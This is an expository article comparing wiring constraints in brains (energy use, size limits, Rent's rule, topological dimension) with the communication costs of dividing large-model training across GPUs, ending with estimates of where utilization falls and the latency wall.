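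The test has weaknesses. Its sample overrepresented primates and included marsupials, which have no corpus callosum. Limb preference may also be a poor behaviour to test, since motor areas have some of the shortest callosal delays in humans. Tasks that depend on the temporal lobes, where delays are longer, would be more likely to reveal an effect of delay. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* notes that scarce data have so far prevented a comprehensive comparison of functional specialisation across primates. Delay may contribute to specialisation, but there is so far little direct evidence that it is the main contributor.

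### The energy spent on communication

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Most of that energy supports activity that continues whether or not the person is doing a particular task. According to *The restless brain*, a task often adds less than 5% to the brain's baseline energy use.

The share of the brain's energy used for communication depends on what counts as communication. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that the cortex uses 3.5 watts for communication and 0.1 watts for computation. It counts pulses travelling along axons and the release of chemical transmitters at synapses as communication. Computation is the process by which a neuron combines its inputs to determine whether it fires.

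On that definition, communication takes 97% of the energy spent on communication and computation together. Fox (2011), in *The Limits of Intelligence*, puts communication at 80% of the human cortex's total energy use. *The restless brain* cites estimates that 60–80% of the whole brain's energy supports signalling, but warns that their basis is uncertain. These percentages are shares of different totals and differ in what they count as communication, so they neither confirm nor contradict one another.

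None of them measures the energy used by white matter alone, because communication also includes transmitter release at synapses, most of which belong to local connections. A ratio of 35 to 1 in one species also doesn't show whether the ratio worsens as brains grow. The shift towards myelinated axons in larger brains counteracts such worsening, since these axons use less energy per signal, though they take up more volume.

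Energy limits how many signals a brain can send. Wang and colleagues calculated from axon sizes and metabolic rates that the cortex could support an average of about 7 pulses per second per axon. Thinner axons would save energy and space, but noise limits how thin they can be. Fox explains that the channels in an axon's membrane sometimes open at random, and in a very thin axon a single opening can set off a false signal.

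### What stopped brains from growing?

Michel Hofman, in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that wiring will stop the primate brain from improving at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, about two and a half times the human volume. In primates, the neocortex takes up a growing share of the brain as the brain enlarges, partly because of its white matter. At 3,000 cubic centimetres, white matter alone would fill about half the brain, compared with about a third in humans. Hofman's curves show that the volume left for structures outside the neocortex, including the cerebellum and brain stem, peaks at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres. In larger brains that volume would shrink, reaching zero at about 8,750 cubic centimetres.

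The calculation extends a fitted curve far beyond the largest living primate brain. Hofman also infers, but does not measure, that processing capacity peaks at the same brain size as the volume outside the neocortex. Other models that Hofman cites put the limit somewhat lower. Prothero and Sundsten calculated that above 2,800 cubic centimetres, the openings through which fibres enter the folds of the cortex would start to shrink. Cochrane and colleagues modelled connections and signal speed, and found the best performance at about twice the present human brain volume.

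These limits apply to one design. Fox's comparison with a honeybee puts an elephant's brain at about 5 kilograms, well above Hofman's threshold. Werbos and Wack report about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of pilot whales, against 16 billion in the human cortex. Wiring did not prevent these animals' brains from reaching that size, though this does not show that they process more information than humans.

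Human brains are well below all three estimates, so something else, perhaps food, may have limited their size first. If a human brain doubled in volume and used the same energy per cubic centimetre, an adult at rest would need 20% more energy. The increase would be larger for a newborn, whose brain, according to Fox, already uses 65% of its resting energy. Hofman replies that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to supply a larger brain, and that heat and metabolism alone are unlikely to limit its size until it is at least ten times larger. The body could therefore deliver the energy, but an animal might still be unable to find enough food reliably.

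Larger brains also create problems at birth and in childhood. A larger head may not fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. Hofman considers this surmountable because much of the brain's growth can take place after birth. But longer development delays reproduction, and natural selection selects against this delay unless the larger brain improves survival or reproduction enough to compensate.

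Enlarging a brain may improve its performance only slightly. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, yet Fox notes that the cow is no smarter. In the model by Cochrane and colleagues, the human brain performs 20–30% below the optimum, so doubling its volume would raise its processing capacity by only about 25–43%.

Wiring is part of the reason for that low return, so its effect is hard to separate from the rival explanations. Natural selection stops favouring a larger brain once the benefit of further growth no longer outweighs the extra food and delayed reproduction it requires, which can happen long before capacity peaks. Slower signals and extra white matter reduce that benefit, so they could have helped stop human brains from growing beyond 1,400 cubic centimetres even if the wiring limit itself is near 3,500. The available evidence does not show how much they contributed.

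## Modules, long links and Rent's rule in brains and chips

A network can save wire by connecting only neighbours, but signals between distant parts must then pass through many elements, and each one adds delay. Suppose a million elements fill a cube, 100 along each edge, and each connects to its six nearest neighbours. A signal between two randomly chosen elements takes about 100 steps. If the links ran to random elements instead, the signal would need only about 8 steps, but the average wire would be 66 times as long.

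A mixture of short and long links gives a much better trade-off between wire length and path length. Redirecting one link in a hundred to a random element makes the average wire about 1.7 times as long. But by a rough estimate, it cuts the typical path from 100 steps to about 20, because signals can cover most of the distance on a few long links. Researchers call a network with dense local connections and short paths a small-world network.

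Brains and chips also group their elements into modules, with many connections inside each module and few between modules. Large modules often contain smaller ones, which may contain still smaller ones. This keeps most signals on short wires, while the long links mainly join modules. Braitenberg's imaginary cortex of 100,000 compartments has one level of modules.

### Rent's rule

In the 1960s E. F. Rent, who worked at IBM, compared the number of logic gates in blocks of computer circuitry with the number of pins on each block. A logic gate performs one elementary operation, and a pin is a point where a wire enters or leaves the block. On logarithmic scales, the blocks lay close to a straight line. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, write the resulting rule as:

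C = k × N^p

Here N is the number of elements in a block, C is the number of connections that cross its boundary, and k is the average number of connections per element. The Rent exponent, p, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how self-contained the blocks are. If p is 0.75, a block with 16 times as many elements has 8 times as many external connections, or half as many per element.

If elements in a flat grid connect only to their neighbours, a block's external connections all cross its edge, so their number grows as N^(1/2), where N is the number of elements in the block. In a three-dimensional grid they cross the block's surface, so their number grows as N^(2/3). An exponent above these baselines means that many connections reach beyond immediate neighbours.

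Rent's rule comes from observation rather than theory, and human-made systems cover almost the whole range of exponents. According to Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, the exponent is close to 1 for a spreadsheet, where every calculation is visible from outside, and much lower for microprocessors with as few pins as possible. It usually falls between 0.5 and 0.7 when engineers pack a system as tightly as they can.

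Scheffer and colleagues mapped about 25,000 neurons in the brain of a fruit fly. For each brain region, they compared the number of sites where neurons release transmitter with the number of neurons with synapses both inside and outside it. Nearly all regions fell within the range for tightly packed human-made systems. The ellipsoid body was just outside it, perhaps because it contains groups of neurons that all connect to one another, which adds many synapses but few external connections.

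Networks that follow Rent's rule can still differ greatly in path length. In the fly, three-quarters of neuron pairs were linked by a path with fewer than three neurons in between, even ignoring weak connections. In a benchmark electronic circuit with about as many elements, a typical path had 60 elements in between. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of connections per element: a gate connects to only a few others, while a typical neuron connects to hundreds.

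### Topological dimension

For a grid with D dimensions, the Rent exponent is 1 − 1/D. Turning this formula round gives any network a *topological dimension*, which describes its pattern of connections regardless of where the elements are:

topological dimension = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

A Rent exponent of 0.75 gives a topological dimension of 4. The elements occupy three-dimensional space, but the number of connections leaving a block grows with the block's size as it would in a four-dimensional grid.

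Fitting such a network into three dimensions lengthens its wires. A four-dimensional grid of 10,000 elements has 10 along each edge, so a signal can cross it in about 10 steps. If the same elements fill an ordinary cube, they are 21.5 spacings across, so each step has to cover about two spacings. On a flat chip they are 100 spacings across, and each step covers ten.

With N elements, the number of steps across the network grows as N^(1/D_topology), while the distance across it grows as N^(1/D_space). Dividing distance by steps gives the average length of a wire, measured in spacings between elements:

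mean length ∝ N^(1/D_space − 1/D_topology)

For a topological dimension of 4, a thousandfold increase in the number of elements makes the average wire about 1.8 times as long in three dimensions and 5.6 times as long on a plane, so stacking a circuit in layers can save a great deal of wire. If the topological dimension is no higher than that of the space, wires need not lengthen at all. *Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints* (2016) found this in blood vessel and fungal networks, which transport material rather than process information. It analysed the networks as two-dimensional and reports topological exponents below 0.5.

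Designers can also choose a much higher dimension. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) proposes an artificial neural network with a Rent exponent of 0.99, compared with about 0.75 in brains and chips. By the formula above, if this network were laid out in three dimensions, making it a thousand times larger would make its average wire nearly ten times as long. Designers of switched networks in data centres make a similar choice about how many connections should leave each block.

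### Four networks compared

*Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) tested whether nervous systems and computer circuits share these properties. It analysed a benchmark circuit of 440 logic gates, the nervous system of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, and two datasets on the human brain. In the first human dataset, drawn from ordinary brain scans of 259 people, two regions counted as connected if their grey-matter volumes varied together from person to person. The second used diffusion scans of five people to trace fibres between regions.

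The researchers measured two Rent exponents for each network. For the topological exponent, software repeatedly split the network in half, cutting as few links as possible and ignoring the elements' positions. For the physical exponent, the researchers placed 5,000 randomly sized boxes over the network's physical layout and counted the elements inside each box and the links crossing its boundary. In theory, the physical exponent of these networks cannot be lower than the topological one, and a good layout brings the two close together.

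| Network | Elements | Dimensions of space | Topological exponent | Topological dimension | Physical exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer circuit | 440 gates | 2 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 3.8 ± 0.6 | 0.901 ± 0.006 |
| *C. elegans* | 277 neurons | 3 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 4.4 ± 1.5 | 0.74 ± 0.07 |
| Human brain, grey-matter scans | 104 regions | 3 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 4.1 ± 1.6 | 0.828 ± 0.005 |
| Human brain, diffusion scans | 1,000 regions | 3 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 4.5 ± 2.1 | 0.782 ± 0.014 |

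The topological exponents are similar, and all four networks had modules within modules, with at least four levels in the circuit and the worm. Wiring cost may not be the only reason for this structure. Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that modular systems adapt more easily because one module can change without endangering the others.

Bassett and colleagues then tested whether the networks use as little wire as possible. They kept every element in place and replaced the links, starting with the shortest set that joined all the elements and then adding the next shortest link until the network had as many links as before. For comparison, they also rewired each network at random. The lengths below are measured in spacings between elements.

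| Network | Mean length: cheapest | Actual | Random | Topological dimension: cheapest | Actual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer circuit | 1.2 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| *C. elegans* | 1.3 | 53.3 | 88.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Human brain, grey-matter scans | 1.9 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Human brain, diffusion scans | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

All four networks use less wire than a random network but more than the minimum, and minimizing the wire lowers the topological dimension of each. Bassett and colleagues conclude that brains and chips use wire sparingly but not minimally, because using less would make their connections too simple. High-performance computers have higher Rent exponents than memory chips, which suggests that the extra wire increases computing ability. The researchers infer a similar benefit in brains but did not test it. *Resolving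 structural variability in network models and the brain* (2013) also found that minimally wired models had longer paths and a lower topological dimension than the human brain.

The evidence for economical wiring is strongest for the human brain. Its wiring is about 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as the minimum, compared with more than six times for the circuit and about 40 times for the worm. The worm's ratio is so high partly because its connections have to reach along its whole body. The circuit's physical Rent exponent is also well above its topological one. These circuit results are weak evidence about industrial chip design, because Bassett and colleagues arranged the gates themselves with an optimisation program.

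The networks are also small or coarse. A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and each of the 1,000 regions in the larger human dataset represents roughly 16 million cortical neurons. In the smaller human dataset, the physical exponent comes from boxes containing fewer than 52 regions, so the power law covers less than two orders of magnitude. Grey-matter volumes give only indirect evidence of connections, and diffusion scans tend to miss long fibres, which could make the exponent too low.

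Even the claim that nervous systems have more than three topological dimensions is less certain than the averages suggest, because the error ranges for all three datasets extend below 3. The Rent exponents stay above two-thirds, the value for a three-dimensional grid, but only slightly in the smaller human dataset. A second method of estimating the dimension gave consistent results, so the claim is plausible, though the exact dimension remains uncertain.

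### Predicting the white-matter exponent

Bassett and colleagues used the human data to predict how white matter grows with grey matter across mammals. They assumed that the number of processing elements is proportional to grey-matter volume, G. They also assumed that the number of connections is proportional to the cross-section of the white matter, which grows as its volume, W, to the power of two-thirds. Substituting both into Rent's rule gives:

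W^(2/3) ∝ G^p, and therefore W ∝ G^(1.5p)

The physical Rent exponents of 0.828 and 0.782 predict white-matter exponents of 1.24 and 1.17, within the measured range of 1.10 to 1.28. The derivation may also explain why white matter outgrows grey matter. A brain connected like a three-dimensional grid would have a Rent exponent of two-thirds, and its white matter would grow only in proportion to its grey matter. With any higher exponent, white matter takes up a larger share of the brain as the brain gets bigger.

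Measurements from one species predict a trend across mammals without being adjusted to fit it, which is impressive. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because any Rent exponent between about 0.73 and 0.85 would give a result within the measured range. The assumption about cross-section is also doubtful. If axons get thicker in larger rodent brains, as Ventura-Antunes and colleagues inferred, each square millimetre of white matter carries fewer of them. Bassett and colleagues also did not measure the Rent exponent of any other mammal.

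The cerebellum could provide a harder test. Its white-matter exponent of 1.13 implies a Rent exponent of about 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the neocortex in the same measurements. Bassett and colleagues could not check this prediction because their human scans did not include the cerebellum.

### How modules change with brain size

In the scans of 103 mammalian species, Puxeddu and colleagues found that as brains get larger, modules become denser and more compact, and the longest 5% of links more often join different modules. The correlations with brain volume were moderate, at 0.47 for the density of connections within modules and 0.35 for the tendency of the longest links to join different modules. In larger brains, physical distance also had a stronger effect on how easily two regions could communicate through the network. Larger brains thus seem to rely more on local processing, which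 rising wiring costs would favour.

Related species tend to have brains of similar size, which alone could produce such trends. Correcting for relatedness weakened some of the correlations but did not remove them. A more serious limitation is that the researchers divided every brain into 200 regions. Brain volumes ranged from 0.08 to about 1,600 cubic centimetres, so the average region ranged from 0.4 cubic millimetres to 8 cubic centimetres. The method could therefore miss any small modules that larger brains add.

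### What wiring length leaves out

Maps of individual neurons let researchers test how much of a brain's structure follows from saving wire. Salova and Kovács (2025), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints*, analysed samples from a fly, a mouse and a human, each with about 6,500 to 17,000 neurons. When they kept all the connections but shuffled the neurons' positions, total wiring became about twice as long in the fly, three times as long in the mouse and more than six times as long in the human. Connected neurons are therefore much closer together than they would be by chance.

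The researchers then built model networks in which the chance of a connection depended only on distance. These had too few hubs, which are neurons with far more partners than average. The largest hub in the mouse sample had 881 partners, about ten times as many as the distance model predicted. A model that reproduced each neuron's number of partners but ignored distance made connections too long, by a factor of 2.6 on average in the mouse. A model that combined the number of partners with total wiring length matched the real networks much better, including in small local patterns such as triangles of connected neurons, although some differences remained. The mouse and human samples were only about a millimetre across, so these results provide little evidence about long-distance white matter.

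Distance explains more when the units are whole brain regions. In *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025) measured axons in a map of the whole fly brain (about 140,000 neurons). The number of neurons fell by nearly two-thirds for each additional 0.03 millimetres of straight-line distance between their input and output sites. A model based on this decline, with one adjustable parameter, reproduced many features of the network linking 75 brain regions. Hubs may matter less at this scale because each region pools the connections of many neurons. But the model did not reproduce how much stronger many links are in one direction than in the other, a difference that Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz consider important for the functional hierarchy of brain regions.

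## What chips must send each other during training

Brains keep most signals on short wires by grouping neurons into modules. Engineers can do something similar with a cluster by choosing which chips work on which part of a model. That choice determines how much data travels and how far.

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which a batch of tokens goes through the model's layers in order. A list of numbers represents each token, and every layer turns it into a new list, the token's activations. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradients, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the size of the activations and gradients. The activations leaving a layer grow with the number of tokens in the batch, and the gradients grow with the number of parameters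 in the model. Whether either has to cross the network depends on how engineers divide the work among the chips.

### The cost of an all-reduce

Suppose each of N chips holds one number and every chip needs the sum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the minimum number of messages, assuming that each message carries the sum its sender has accumulated so far. No chip can have the full sum before the (N − 1)th message, because the numbers on the N − 1 other chips all have to reach it. At that point only one chip has the total, so the other N − 1 chips must each receive at least one more message. The minimum is therefore 2(N − 1) messages, which gives an average of:

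words received per chip = 2(N − 1) ÷ N

A word is one number, which often takes 2 bytes in training. For every number the chips sum, each chip receives 1 word if there are 2 chips, 1.75 if there are 8, 1.98 if there are 128, and still fewer than 2 if there are a million.

Chips can reach this minimum by dividing up the additions. If 128 chips need to sum a long list of gradients, each handles one 128th of the list. It receives the other 127 chips' values for its part, adds them to its own, and then receives the 127 finished parts from the others. With more chips there are more parts, but each is smaller, so the amount of data per chip barely changes.

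The time can still grow with the number of chips, N, because chips often pass the data around a ring, which takes 2(N − 1) transfers in succession. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 1,024 GPUs and found that each transfer around the ring was so small that latency dominated the communication time. Switches that do the additions themselves can reduce the traffic. Each chip then sends its numbers once and receives the total once, which roughly halves the data it receives. NVIDIA says its version of this technique reduces network congestion by up to 50%.

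### Four ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* divides the batch among copies of the model, which then combine their gradients in an all-reduce. The traffic depends on the size of the model but not on the number of tokens.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. At 2 bytes each, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, and the research firm SemiAnalysis lists 278 gigabytes of usable memory for each GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 racks. One method stores a different part of the parameters on each chip, and each chip fetches the rest layer by layer as needed. The other three methods divide the model's computation among the chips as well as its parameters.

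*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrices inside each layer across a group of chips, which must all-reduce their partial sums before they can continue. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts four all-reduces per layer in a standard model and notes that chips typically can't overlap them with computing.

*Pipeline parallelism* divides the model into stages, each with its own layers. A stage sends activations to the next one during the forward pass and receives the matching gradients during the backward pass. The stages do not sum their results, so only one list of numbers per token crosses each boundary in each direction.

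*Expert parallelism* places different experts on different chips. Experts are alternative blocks within a model's layer, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. The chips therefore exchange activations in an all-to-all, in which each chip can send different data to every other chip. A layer with experts needs four all-to-alls per training step, because the forward and backward passes each need one to send tokens' data out and one to bring it back.

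Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the traffic of the whole cluster for one step, in words:

| Method | What it divides | What crosses the network | Words per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients of the parameters | 2 × N_p × (N_DP − 1) |
| Tensor | The matrices in each layer | Partial sums | about 8 × b × L × √(d_ff × d_model × N_TP) |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Activations and their gradients | 2 × b × d_model × (N_PP × i − 1) |
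| Expert | The experts in each layer | Activations and their gradients | 2 × b × d_model × (L − 1) × (N_EP − 1) ÷ N_EP |

N_p is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in the batch and L the number of layers. d_model is the number of values that represent each token between layers, and d_ff is the larger number used inside a layer. N_DP is the number of copies of the model, N_TP the number of chips that share each layer, N_PP the number of pipeline stages and N_EP the number of groups into which the experts are split. i is the number of separate blocks of layers in each stage, which is 1 in a simple pipeline.

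The square root appears because large tensor groups cut each matrix along both its height and its width. Small groups cut along only one dimension, and their traffic is 4 × b × L × d_model × (N_TP − 1). This is half the traffic of a standard model, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified layer with two all-reduces instead of four. Their expert formula is also a low estimate for most real models, because it assumes that each token goes to a single expert and continues from there without returning.

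### Idle time in a pipeline

If a whole batch moved through a four-stage pipeline together, only one stage would work at a time, and each would be idle for 75% of the step. Engineers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches that follow one another. The last stage still has to wait while the first microbatch passes through the N_PP − 1 stages before it, and the same happens in reverse during the backward pass. This gives:

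idle fraction = (N_PP − 1) ÷ (N_PP − 1 + m)

With four stages, each stage is idle 43% of the time (3/7) if the batch is split into 4 microbatches, and 16% of the time (3/19) if it is split into 16. But each chip has to read its parameters from memory again for every microbatch, so very small microbatches waste time on memory reads.

Engineers can also interleave the layers, giving each stage several separate blocks instead of one continuous run. With i blocks per stage, each microbatch goes through the pipeline i times, and i × m replaces m in the formula. With 4 microbatches and four blocks per stage, the idle fraction falls from 43% to 16%, but each token crosses 15 boundaries instead of 3. Another type of schedule can eliminate the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but it uses about twice as much memory.

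### Surface and volume

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix of I × K numbers by one of K × J takes I × J × K multiplications, which is the volume of a block with sides I, J and K. The two input matrices and the result correspond to three faces of this block. Dividing the work among chips cuts the block into smaller pieces. The number of multiplications each chip does is the volume of its piece, and the amount of data it must exchange is roughly proportional to the piece's surface area.

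Halving all three sides makes eight times as many pieces, each with an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface, so the ratio of communication to arithmetic doubles. If the model and the batch stay the same, this ratio grows as the cube root of the number of chips. The same geometry gave the two-thirds power in Rent's rule for blocks of a three-dimensional grid.

For a given volume, a cube has the smallest surface of any rectangular block. When eight chips share a block measuring 1,000 on each side, the two passes require 14 million words of traffic if the block is cut into eight flat slabs and 6 million if it is cut into eight cubes, by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula.

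Data parallelism splits the batch, tensor parallelism splits the two dimensions of the matrices, and pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. For a large cluster with a fixed model and batch, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that traffic is lowest when engineers increase all three together. With 16 times as many chips, the best arrangement has twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many chips sharing each layer. Total traffic then doubles, whereas putting all the extra chips into data parallelism would multiply the gradient traffic by about 16.

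Even with the best arrangement, each chip would have a sixteenth of the arithmetic but an eighth of the traffic, so the ratio of traffic to arithmetic would still double. The calculation leaves out latency and pipeline idle time, which can change the best proportions.

### Link speeds within and between racks

NVIDIA says each GPU in a GB300 rack can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the rest of the rack, counting both directions. A GPU can therefore receive 0.9 terabytes per second from its rack, nine times as much as from the network outside. NVIDIA says racks of the next generation, Vera Rubin, are now in full production.

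| Per GPU | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP per second) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (FLOP per second) | 5 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 |
| Links within the rack, each way | 0.9 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s |
| Links between racks, each way | 0.1 TB/s | 0.225 TB/s |

The Rubin figure for links within the rack is lower than the 1.8 terabytes per second each way that NVIDIA's preliminary datasheet of June 2026 implies. At 16-bit precision, arithmetic and links within the rack have sped up by about the same factor. At 8-bit precision, arithmetic is 3.5 times as fast as in the GB300, but the links are only 1.7 times as fast.

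### One training step in numbers

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), 8 chips shared each layer, the pipeline had 16 stages, Meta ran 128 copies of the model, and each batch contained 16 million tokens. Suppose a company used the same arrangement on 16,384 GB300 GPUs to train a dense model with 400 billion parameters, 80 layers, a d_model of 25,000 and a d_ff of 100,000.

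Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so one step takes 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP, or 2.3 × 10^15 per chip. At peak 16-bit speed, that is 0.94 seconds of computing. The formulas above, with 2 bytes per word, give the traffic:

| Traffic | Data received per chip | Link | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 109 GB | Within the rack | 0.12 s |
| Data | 12.4 GB | Between racks | 0.12 s |
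| Pipeline | 7.7 GB | Between racks | 0.08 s |

The pipeline figure assumes interleaving, which treats the five layers in each stage as separate blocks. Each copy of the model processes 125,000 tokens per step, split into 16 microbatches of about 7,800. A simple pipeline would be idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. Interleaving reduces this to 15/95, or 16%, but increases the traffic from 1.5 to 7.7 gigabytes per chip.

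*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, in How To Scale Your Model, explains that communication slows training only when chips cannot overlap it with computing. Most data-parallel traffic can overlap. Once a chip finishes the backward pass for one layer, it can exchange that layer's gradients while it works on the next. The exchange takes 12 milliseconds, well within the 125 that the next layer's backward pass takes. Only the gradients of the last layer processed have no computing left to overlap with. After the update, the chips receive the new parameters in the same way, and only the first layer has to wait for them. About 25 of the 124 milliseconds of data-parallel traffic therefore delay the training step.

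Pipeline transfers can overlap with work on other microbatches, but tensor traffic usually cannot, so it adds its full 0.12 seconds to the step. The largest loss is the 0.20 seconds that chips spend waiting for other pipeline stages. The whole step takes about 1.28 seconds, and the chips compute for 73% of it.

The example is optimistic. With four all-reduces per layer instead of two, tensor traffic would double and the share of time spent computing would fall to about 66%. Real links and chips also run below peak speed. In five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, Li, Liu and colleagues found that communication took up as much as 20% to 55% of each step. They do not name the models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from slower hardware.

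Faster arithmetic makes communication take longer relative to computing. In the example, tensor traffic takes 13% as long as computing on a GB300 and 12% on a Rubin GPU. If the chips computed with 8-bit numbers but still exchanged 16-bit ones, those figures would rise to 26% on a GB300 and 54% on Rubin. Exchanging 8-bit numbers as well would halve them to 13% and 27%.

In data-parallel training, a chip's arithmetic and its gradient traffic are both proportional to the number of parameters it holds, so the ratio between them depends on how many tokens each copy of the model processes per step, not on the model's size. On GB300 GPUs, computing takes as long as exchanging gradients when each copy processes about 17,000 tokens per step. Each copy in the example processes 125,000, so computing takes longer than the exchange.

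If the company dropped the pipeline and trained 2,048 copies instead of 128, each copy would get only 7,800 tokens. Exchanging gradients would then take 2 seconds, more than twice as long as the computation. A larger batch would give each copy more computation per exchange, but this helps only up to the critical batch size.

### Matching traffic to distance

Spreading each tensor group over several racks would force its 109 gigabytes through links with a ninth of the bandwidth. The exchange would take 1.1 seconds instead of 0.12, which is longer than the computing, and the chips could not mask the delay by working during it. Tensor traffic accounts for 84% of the data sent in the example. Li, Liu and colleagues measured more than 99% in models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. Placing each tensor group within one rack therefore keeps most of the traffic off the slower links between racks.

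Expert traffic can exceed tensor traffic. If the layers in the example held experts split into 64 groups, and each token went to one expert per layer, each chip would receive about 7.6 gigabytes per step. Sending each token to eight experts and returning the results could raise this to about 121 gigabytes.

Meta follows this logic in training runs with more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Li, Golden and colleagues. It keeps tensor and expert traffic inside a zone, one section of a building. Pipeline traffic travels between zones, and data-parallel traffic between buildings. Of all traffic, 11.3% leaves a building.

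Meta sends gradients the farthest, even though pipeline traffic is smaller in the example, because the frequency and timing of transfers matter as well as the amount of data. Each layer's parameters and gradients cross between copies only about twice per step, and most of these transfers overlap with computing. A pipeline boundary in the example would carry 160 separate transfers per step, and a late one can delay the next stage.

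Models with many experts can reverse the order. Each expert adds parameters, and therefore gradients, but does not increase the activations that pass between pipeline stages. Li, Golden and colleagues tested both arrangements on small clusters, with the bandwidth between sites cut to a sixteenth of what full-speed communication would need. A model without experts trained 28% faster when data-parallel traffic, rather than pipeline traffic, crossed between the sites, while a model with 128 experts trained 49% faster with pipeline traffic crossing instead.

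## How large a training run can get before communication stops it

On 16,384 GPUs, careful placement of the traffic keeps the chips computing for most of each step. Larger models need far more chips, and each chip then has less arithmetic to do between exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month run on H100 GPUs can get. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, they found that utilization starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP the run reaches the latency wall, and no number of chips can finish a larger one in three months. Both figures are calculated from stated assumptions, and changing only the assumption about batch size can move them by several orders of magnitude.

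### The latency wall

Some parts of training have to happen in sequence. A layer cannot start until the previous layer has finished, and a step cannot start until the previous step has updated the parameters. If each operation takes some minimum time, the whole run also has a minimum time.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simplified model in which each layer consists of two matrix multiplications. A forward pass through L layers and a backward pass through the same layers therefore take 4L multiplications in sequence. (The backward pass also calculates the gradients of the parameters, but no other layer has to wait for those.) If each multiplication takes at least t_L, including communication, then:

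minimum time per step = 4 × L × t_L

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, b. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of arithmetic by using about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters then needs 20N ÷ b steps, so the run takes at least 80 × N × L × t_L ÷ b. Setting this equal to the time available, t_train, gives the largest model that can finish:

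N = (b ÷ L) × t_train ÷ (80 × t_L)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a t_L of 9 microseconds. Half of that time is the least an A100 GPU took in their tests to complete a matrix multiplication, however small, and the other half allows for messages between chips. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. Those steps process 8.7 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the run takes 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

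Current training is far from this limit. The step in the GB300 example took 1.28 seconds, about 350 times the minimum. A run at the limit would need 2.9 billion H100s even if they all worked at peak speed, which is about 2,600 times the capacity of Colossus 2.

The size of a run in FLOP grows with the square of N, so halving the latency, which would double the largest possible N, would raise the limit fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's could cut latency about tenfold at most, which would raise the limit by a factor of 100. Errors in the inputs are also squared, and the researchers describe the result as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

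### Where utilization starts to fall

Bandwidth becomes a problem in much smaller training runs. A model with ten times as many parameters also needs ten times as many tokens, so training it takes 100 times as much arithmetic. Finishing in the same three months takes 100 times as many chips. But if the batch stays the same size, one step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

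A chip's share of the work can become too small to keep it busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight H100s as one unit, which multiplies a square block of parameters by the activations of a group of tokens. The smaller the block, the more data the server exchanges relative to its arithmetic. For the arithmetic to take as long as the exchange, the block must measure about 26,400 parameters on each side. The group must also contain about 590 tokens, because the server rereads its memory for every group, and with fewer tokens the reading takes longer than the arithmetic.

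These minimums limit how many servers one step can use. With 100 layers and a 4-million-token batch, a model with 12.6 trillion parameters can use about 305,000 servers, or 2.4 million GPUs. In three months at peak speed, those GPUs perform 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, the amount needed to train that model. To finish training in the same time, a larger model would need more GPUs than it could keep busy.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also ran a fuller simulation that searches for the best way to divide the work, and it gave almost the same limit. They defined the limit as the size at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Faster chips do not necessarily raise it. The limit fell from 3 × 10^28 FLOP for the A100 to 2 × 10^28 for its successor, the H100, because arithmetic had sped up more than memory and links.

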